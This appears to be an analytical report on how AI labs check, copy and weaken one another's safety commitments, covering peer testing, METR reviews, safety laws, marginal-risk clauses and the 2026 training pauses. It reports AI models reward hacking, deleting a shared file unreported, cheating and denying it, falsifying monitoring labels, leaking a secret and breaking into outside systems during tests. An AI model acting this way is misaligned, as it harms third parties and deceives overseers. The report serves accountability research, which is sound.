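Some evidence suggests that Grok 4 became safer in the weeks after its release. Stein-Perlman writes that it had no meaningful safeguards in July. By late August xAI had added filters and safety instructions, possibly in part because rivals had complained about chemical weapons. These protections were weaker than the card implied. About a week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still complied when Stein-Perlman asked for detailed procedures for making the nerve agent sarin. A week later it refused, apparently because xAI had started to block certain words.

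That was an improvement, though a shallow one, and the card helped by giving an outsider a specific claim to test. But Stein-Perlman doesn't work for a rival, and he found the problem by using the model, which he could have done without a card.

Grok had become more honest by April 2026, but this is weaker evidence. Grok 4 had already met xAI's threshold, so the framework didn't require the improvement. xAI thought the improvement might have come from the model getting better at following instructions.

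The worst failure came after xAI had begun publishing cards regularly. CNN (2026) reported in February that Grok had for weeks produced sexual images of women and children without their consent before the company stopped it. xAI's first card had described filters against requests for child sexual abuse material, but its tests measured only text or the use of software tools, not the images Grok could make.

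## Can rivals and outsiders see whether a lab keeps its promises?

Anyone can notice a missing model card, but many promises in the labs' safety frameworks concern what happens inside the company. A framework may say which tests staff will run before they start using a new model, or when training will stop. A rival that suspects a lab of breaking such a promise usually cannot check.

### What a rival can and can't see

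Released models are the easiest thing to check because a rival can buy access and run its own tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described models from several developers sabotaging code, helping with fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor other AI systems. Two of the five researchers work at Anthropic.

A rival can also compare a model's behavior with the rules its maker has published for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an October 2025 project that tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI with more than 300,000 questions. The project found thousands of cases in which the published rules contradicted themselves or left the right answer unclear. In those cases, even a rival with full access to the model couldn't show that the model had broken a rule.

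Former employees can also provide information about a lab's conduct. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). He then joined Anthropic. His complaint was credible because he had worked at OpenAI, but it described the company's general priorities and didn't identify a test it had skipped.

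Rivals can't see a lab's unreleased models, how it trains them, or how its staff use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model identified only as "Model 2". This was the company's most capable model in mid-July, and no competitor could have tested it.

Sometimes the lab itself doesn't know what its models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during three security tests that should have had no internet connection. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a batch, which staff noticed in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit evaluator. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched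 about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

No rival could have found the January break-in. METR hadn't found it either, but preparing records for an outsider led Anthropic to look again.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, so the results mostly show how the models themselves behave.

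OpenAI (2025) reported four main sets of results:

- Claude was good at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the instructions contained a secret password and the user tried to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 protected it every time.
- Claude was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. In one scenario, though, part of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.
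- On difficult factual questions, Claude refused to answer as often as 70% of the time. The OpenAI models refused less and made up more answers.
- On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it didn't.

OpenAI's researchers could also read Claude's reasoning, which sometimes showed more than the score did. In a harder version of the password test, Opus 4 recognised that the user was trying to trick it and decided to refuse, but then revealed the password while explaining its refusal.

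Anthropic's tests put OpenAI's models in simulated situations that might lead them to flatter a user, help with misuse, sabotage a task or protect themselves. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned and that o3 did best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

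The GPT-4.1 result is the best argument for having rivals test each other's models. In April, OpenAI had refused to publish a system card for that model. Four months later, a competitor published some of the safety results that a card might have contained.

The exercise probably did less to change either company's conduct. OpenAI replied that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and that its new model, GPT-5, was much better on flattery and misuse. But GPT-5 came out before the results, and OpenAI credited part of the improvement to a new training method of its own. OpenAI did say that some of Anthropic's more unusual scenarios were useful for checking its models in situations it didn't normally test.

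Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted more labs to test one another's models, according to *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off some of OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of use. Zaremba said the dispute had nothing to do with the tests, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

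The two companies don't seem to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic's blog lists no second one up to July 2026, although its researchers have kept testing other companies' models without a joint arrangement. They can test a released model with its safeguards on without permission, but they need the rival's permission to switch those safeguards off, and a lab that expects to do badly can refuse.

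The exercise also left out unreleased models, possibly because, as Felstead suggests, the companies feared trouble under antitrust law. OpenAI warned that its comparisons weren't exact, because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

### What an invited evaluator can see

A lab may show an independent evaluator things it would not show a competitor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but xAI did not.

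METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In one report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it called "relatively lightweight". It reviews Anthropic's case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, so they could check its argument and evidence but not the company's underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

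Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought it was low mainly because Anthropic's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival who read the public report carefully would therefore still have overestimated the monitoring.

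On 15 October Anthropic gave METR much better access. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access comparable to an Anthropic employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

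Anthropic used that power heavily in the first assessment under the new terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the removals, and it published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss.

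Anthropic withheld the evidence to keep it from its rivals, which is reasonable if the evidence would help them build more capable models faster. But competitors who want to know whether Anthropic is keeping its promises have to trust what METR says.

The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Safety frameworks depend on such thresholds, so a rival would want to know whether a model has crossed one. Even with extensive private data, METR could say only that it was plausible.

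Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety was premature. She argued that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. They do publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just better at those tests. She doubts that anyone can develop safety standards while relying on experts' private judgment.

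Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the arrangement on the grounds that some of the information would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Both points are fair, and a published judgment from METR is much better than nothing. A competitor that quotes it will be more convincing than one that makes the same accusation on its own authority.

METR's criticisms of Anthropic, however, are public partly because Anthropic gave METR access. A lab that denies evaluators access gives its rivals much less to quote, and may look better as a result. Rivals could counter this by criticising labs that refuse inspection, since a refusal is as easy to see as a missing card.

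### Comparing how often agents cheat

Evaluators can also test released models from outside the companies. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures reward hacking, which is when an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. Each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs every variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

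Gray Swan's results for 20 models include these:

| Model | Lab | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

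OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven best scores. But scores for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single figure for each lab would be misleading. A competitor could criticize Google over Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google could fairly reply that Gemini 4 Neon is newer and much better.

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the companies that make them, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) points out in its account of the tracker. Gray Swan's figures are valuable because one outsider ran the same tests on every lab's agents. They also avoid some of the problems of the 2025 exercise, in which each company brought its own tests and chose whether to take part.

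The low scores don't show that the best models rarely cheat in general. In July the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and caught all five cheating, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The models and tasks differed from those behind the low scores, and harder tasks may well lead an agent to cheat more.

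It is too early to tell whether the tracker will change what any lab does. A lab near the bottom of the table will probably be embarrassed, but the labs have never agreed on an acceptable rate of cheating, so a lab doesn't break a promise by scoring badly. The score also can't show whether the lab ran the tests its own framework required before release.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 makes part of the system card norm a legal requirement. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. The law counts a model as deployed once it is available for others to use, so a developer could not easily justify publishing nothing by calling the model a "preview", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

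The law also requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so rivals don't see them. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

A watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged a breach in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated high in hacking ability. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required extra protection against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI hadn't provided it. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the protection was needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods.

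The Midas Project could make that accusation by comparing OpenAI's published framework with its published description of the model. A rival could have done the same. The law now made it illegal for OpenAI to break its framework, but it didn't settle what the framework meant.

Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which adds audits. An auditor might be able to check whether a test took place, which no one can learn from a published framework.

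Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that follow the safety and security chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most powerful models, and the AI Office checks it.

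Breaking the AI Act can cost a company far more than breaking California's law. A fine of 3% on a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. That is a serious threat, though the Commission's power to fine is new. The act also covers models used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that nobody has worked out in detail what the act's duties mean for a model in everyday internal use.

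The White House Accord of September 2026 creates no legal duty. Each company has promised to hire an outside auditor of its own choosing by 31 December. A company that missed the deadline would lose only goodwill, mainly the administration's. In early December, no company could yet have broken that promise because the deadline had not passed.

Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. The first auditors may start work before anyone has told them what to check, a situation much like the one Cotra worried about.

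The accord may partly explain METR's new access to Anthropic, which came two weeks after the signing. But Anthropic had separately promised stronger outside assessment in September, and METR had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for months.

### Do these laws replace peer pressure?

Laws like these arguably make rivals' complaints unnecessary. If California can sue a lab for ignoring its own framework, a post from a competitor's employee adds little. Such a post might even become less effective, because the lab can answer that it has complied with the law.

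The usual reply is that disclosure laws give rivals something to base a complaint on. SB 53, for example, requires labs to publish their frameworks and risk assessments. The Midas Project's complaint relied on documents of this kind, and in 2025, before the law existed, researchers criticised xAI because one was missing.

But the reply works only for information that becomes public. California's summaries of internal risks and the reports to the EU's AI Office go to officials, who can act on them without telling anyone else. Rivals will learn from them only if a regulator brings a case or publishes its findings. The American nuclear institute also kept its grades from the public, but its members heard one another's grades.

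SB 53 punishes a lab for breaking its promises but mostly lets it decide what to promise, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. The attorney general can't do much about a framework that is weak but honestly followed. Rivals can still read it, compare it with their own, and say publicly that it isn't good enough.

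## Do labs copy each other's safeguards, or each other's retreats?

AI labs read one another's safety frameworks for both ideas and faults. A lab may adopt a safeguard after seeing a rival do so, but it may also decide that it can't keep one without falling behind once a rival has dropped it. Anthropic designed its safety policy partly in the hope that other labs would raise their own standards to match.

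### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. xAI issued a draft that month and finished it in August. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had a framework, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit.

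Under Anthropic's "race to the top" theory, a company that announces strong safeguards gives others a reason to introduce similar ones, which in time become an industry standard or a law (Anthropic, 2026). After two and a half years, Anthropic judged that this part of its plan had worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google took eight months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, in a critical newsletter post titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic got OpenAI and DeepMind to write their frameworks.

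Government summits explain the later frameworks better than Anthropic's example does. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs that month, seventeen months after Anthropic.

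OpenAI is the best evidence for the race to the top, because it published its policy five months before the Seoul summit. But it may have been responding to a proposal from the evaluator METR as much as to Anthropic's example. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of such policies, before he joined Anthropic.

Anthropic's example probably mattered most through governments. Karnofsky observes that it is much easier for regulators to require something companies already do. When officials met in Seoul, they could point to existing frameworks and ask the other companies for the same.

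But copying a framework doesn't commit a lab to much unless it leads to real safeguards. Anthropic's own framework sometimes did lead to them. Karnofsky credits it with the filters that stop Claude from helping to make chemical and biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to work on those filters, including by dealing with customers' requests for exemptions, and he doubts the company would have managed this without a public goal. Anthropic says some other companies have since built similar filters. They may have been copying Anthropic or responding to alarming results from their own tests.

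### Clauses that let a lab follow a rival down

A framework can also state when a lab may match a careless competitor. A marginal-risk clause lets a lab relax its safeguards if a rival has already released a comparably risky model with weaker ones, on the grounds that the lab's own model would then add little to the danger. Williams and colleagues found clauses of this kind, some explicit and some only implied, in at least six frameworks in October 2025. Four belonged to frontier labs:

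| Lab | When the clause appeared | What could loosen the safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, narrowed that September | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security | None spelled out |
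| Meta | February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | None spelled out |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |

Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available, which might include a competitor's model.

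OpenAI attached the most conditions. The last condition keeps it from becoming the least careful lab, but still lets it weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose three labs have safeguards that rate 9 out of 10, and a fourth releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 2. If the three labs all followed OpenAI's rule, and each judged that overall risk would barely rise, they could all lower their safeguards to 3.

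Meta's definition of danger depends partly on what other labs release. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. If two labs released equally dangerous models in the same week, a terrorist could use either one, so on a literal reading neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

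### When is such a clause defensible?

Comparing a new risk with an existing one is normal. One test in European transport rules, for example, is whether a new system is at least as safe as current ones. Using a competitor's lapse as the standard is much stranger. As Williams and colleagues point out, an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths.

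The argument for matching a careless rival is strongest when the danger is deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get full help with a weapon from one model, blocking the same help on another may protect nobody. But this assumes that:

- the terrorist knows about the unguarded model and what it can do;
- switching to it is easy;
- using both models together is no more helpful than using one.

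Williams and colleagues think the first two are questionable and the third is unlikely, because different models have different strengths.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot encourages some vulnerable users to harm themselves, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to the same danger. The argument is weaker still for models that might escape their developers' control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

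A clause is therefore easiest to defend if it covers only misuse, and if the unguarded model is well known, easy to use and at least as capable. The lab also has to establish these facts about a competitor's model, which is difficult. Anthropic was unsure whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, needed stronger safeguards when it turned them on in May 2025. A rival may also keep some of its safeguards confidential, and so look more careless than it is. And a lab in a close race has a motive to believe the worst of its competitor.

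Standards could fall even if every lab made these judgements perfectly. They could fall suddenly if one reckless release allowed several labs to relax them at once. They could also fall gradually, which Williams and colleagues compare to water heating up too slowly for a frog to notice.

Suppose a rule lets each new model add 5% to the existing risk. The first release raises the risk from 100 to 105, and the second raises it from 105 to 110.25. After ten releases the risk is 100 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 163, even though every lab has followed the rule. Four labs that each released three models a year would reach that level in ten months. Requiring labs to keep the total within 5% of its original level would prevent this, because the second release would break the rule.

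The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group, has warned of this "risk creep". Labs also have a legal reason to be wary of using their clauses, because a company that installs a safeguard and later removes it will struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, explained what this meant for its current safeguards, called ASL-3. If a model needed ASL-3 security, which protects against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and Anthropic couldn't provide it immediately, the company would "pause training" of any equally capable model until the security was ready. The marginal-risk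 clause was in a footnote.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that can do the work of a top research team. Anthropic recommends that any lab with such a model have security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. The company itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and public reports on the risks. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

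Anthropic still promises to delay such a model if necessary in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, it will wait until it is at least as safe as they are. It promises nothing definite for a close race with one careless rival, the situation the new policy was meant to prepare for. In terms of the assurance game, Anthropic's promise to be careful in a close race depends on its rivals being careful too.

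Anthropic has since softened this a little. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where its promises to delay don't apply. A rival couldn't easily show that Anthropic had broken its promise to consider pausing.

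#### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that a careful lab that stopped alone would fall behind, leaving the least careful developers to set the pace. It admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen". It also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. An executive told TIME that unilateral promises made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

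Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason for it that has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down drastically, perhaps for years. This put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he expected the pressure to get worse.

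#### What critics and defenders said

Mowshowitz sums up the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the labs had given in to their incentives, but that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because its people "always talk such a big game about safety".

People also disagreed about how firm the old promise had been. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where his essay also appeared, insisted that the old text was very clear about when Anthropic would pause. The commenter thought people should now expect less of such policies, which were supposed to lead to regulation.

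Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were critical at first but came to approve cautiously. They had already doubted that Anthropic would keep its promise to pause alone, and if it was going to break that promise, they preferred that it say so openly. They also noted that it hadn't weakened any safeguard already in place. But they thought a real pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk would not be. They also thought Anthropic could make more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on safety.

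Their main worry about other labs was that these labs would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without publishing more in return. Karnofsky, however, hopes other labs will make similar changes. He thinks promises of this kind achieve little, since he doesn't believe one would make any frontier lab slow down significantly on its own. He also says some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

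OpenAI soon gave some reason to doubt his prediction. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company slowed work on Astra in August 2026, as its own framework required. This suggests that a promise to slow down could still have some effect.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest comparison of the labs' safety practices. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in each area, using evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey. The institute then averaged their grades.

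| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score in July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | D | F | 0.47 | F |
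| Mistral (France) | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Small changes mean little, because OpenAI missed another C+ by just 0.02 and the institute had added two indicators since the last edition, one on military use and one on how companies respond to harm.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made the promises depend on what competitors did. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Yet Anthropic kept its overall grade and still had the best mark for safety frameworks. If several labs retreat at about the same time, a ranking does little to penalize any of them.

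The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as grading companies. Tegmark, its chair, said in its press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Companies can earn credit in the index for answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's fears. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to modify, because their customers add the safety controls.

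These are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinions. The finding about weakened promises depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare the old and new wording.

### Do retreats spread faster?

Adoption dates don't clearly show that labs copy each other's retreats faster than their safeguards. The six companies with marginal-risk clauses took seventeen months to adopt frameworks, from September 2023 to February 2025, and only six to adopt the clauses, from October 2024 to April 2025. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon put the clauses in their first frameworks, so they had no stricter policy to retreat from. METR had also suggested an escape clause when it proposed such policies in September 2023, and Anthropic's first policy had a narrow one for extreme emergencies. Counted from then, the clauses took nineteen months, slightly longer than the frameworks.

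It is also hard to show that labs copied Anthropic's February 2026 retreat. Google and OpenAI had made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did about a year earlier. Anthropic may have been following them, although it didn't cite any rival's retreat as its reason. It was reacting mainly to what it expected careless competitors to do.

Retreats don't always last, either. In February 2025 Google wrote that its use of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September, though it kept the narrower clause about security.

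The clearest case of several labs weakening their safeguards together concerns military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Each company's decision made it harder for the others to keep their bans, but they were also all responding to the same demand from defence departments.

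All this evidence concerns written promises, and there is much less about the safeguards themselves. Williams and colleagues give no example of a lab that has relaxed a safeguard under its marginal-risk clause. The best example of labs matching a rival's stronger safeguard is the filters against biological weapons, though the cause is uncertain. A newer test is whether rivals copy the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026. Williams and Freund wrote the following month that no other frontier lab explained its decisions in such a structured way.

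In the long run, labs have more reason to copy each other's retreats than each other's safeguards. Adding a safeguard costs money and may annoy customers, while dropping one saves money. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate promises that cut into their returns.

Under Anthropic's current policy, if a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Unless Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises a delay only if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful. If there were four such competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have a 41% chance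 (0.8⁴) of getting it about all four. This promise wouldn't apply if even one competitor were careless, or had excellent safeguards but kept them secret.

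## Did labs push one another into the training pauses of 2026?

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had stopped some of their training for safety reasons. The dates suggest that each company was reacting to its own models' behaviour rather than to its rival. Each had just learned that its models had broken into other organisations' computers, and each seems to have stopped work before the other announced a pause. The labs had been talking all summer about slowing down together, and some people in the industry credited a letter on the subject signed by more than a thousand of their employees. Rivals probably had less effect on the decisions to pause than on what the two companies discovered about their own models and how much of it they told the public.

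Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Within a company, pacing means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Across the field, it means a process that keeps competitors from racing one another, which requires governments as well as companies and a way to check who is complying. A lab can do the first kind alone. All the pauses that summer were of the first kind, although both companies were also calling for field-wide pacing at the time.

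### The offer and the letter

Anthropic made its conditional offer to slow down in early June, in *When AI builds itself*. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. No system for verifying or governing a pause existed, so the offer didn't require Anthropic to change anything that summer, and a rival couldn't accept it just by stopping. Quartz (2026) noted that Anthropic had not called for any single lab to pause immediately. Anthropic's reason was that a lab stopping alone would achieve little beyond changing who was in front.

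OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins by Claude models.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out between those two disclosures, on 28 July. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave the total as 1,224 a day later, and by 12 August Deseret News (2026) put it at 1,376. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and included Amodei, two of Anthropic's other co-founders, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

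The AI workers who signed the letter asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development in case that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask any company to stop, so a lab could support the letter without changing its own plans. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. A ​petition that a company helps write is unlikely to shame it, but endorsing the petition might make it awkward for the company to be seen racing ahead a few weeks later.

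### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI stopped work in stages, most of which it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July incident, it stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart. OpenAI gave no exact date for the initial stop, but it had disclosed the incident a week before the letter appeared, so the stop almost certainly came before the letter.

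On 5 August OpenAI's staff began to talk publicly about the slowdown. One of them, Michael Dalton, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. Two days later OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had stronger safeguards. The company also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

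The pause that made headlines affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its training environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, with no restart date. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Liu (2026) reported in *急踩刹车*, for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

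OpenAI didn't say when the two weeks began, but it wrote about them in the past tense on 18 August, so they had probably started by 4 August. That would be before 7 August, when OpenAI says it determined that Astra might be Critical.

Some of the lasting changes took substantial resources. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning that involved tools, for any model above a certain capability, and estimated that the monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. Staff are supposed to stop a run if the system flags a serious breach and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

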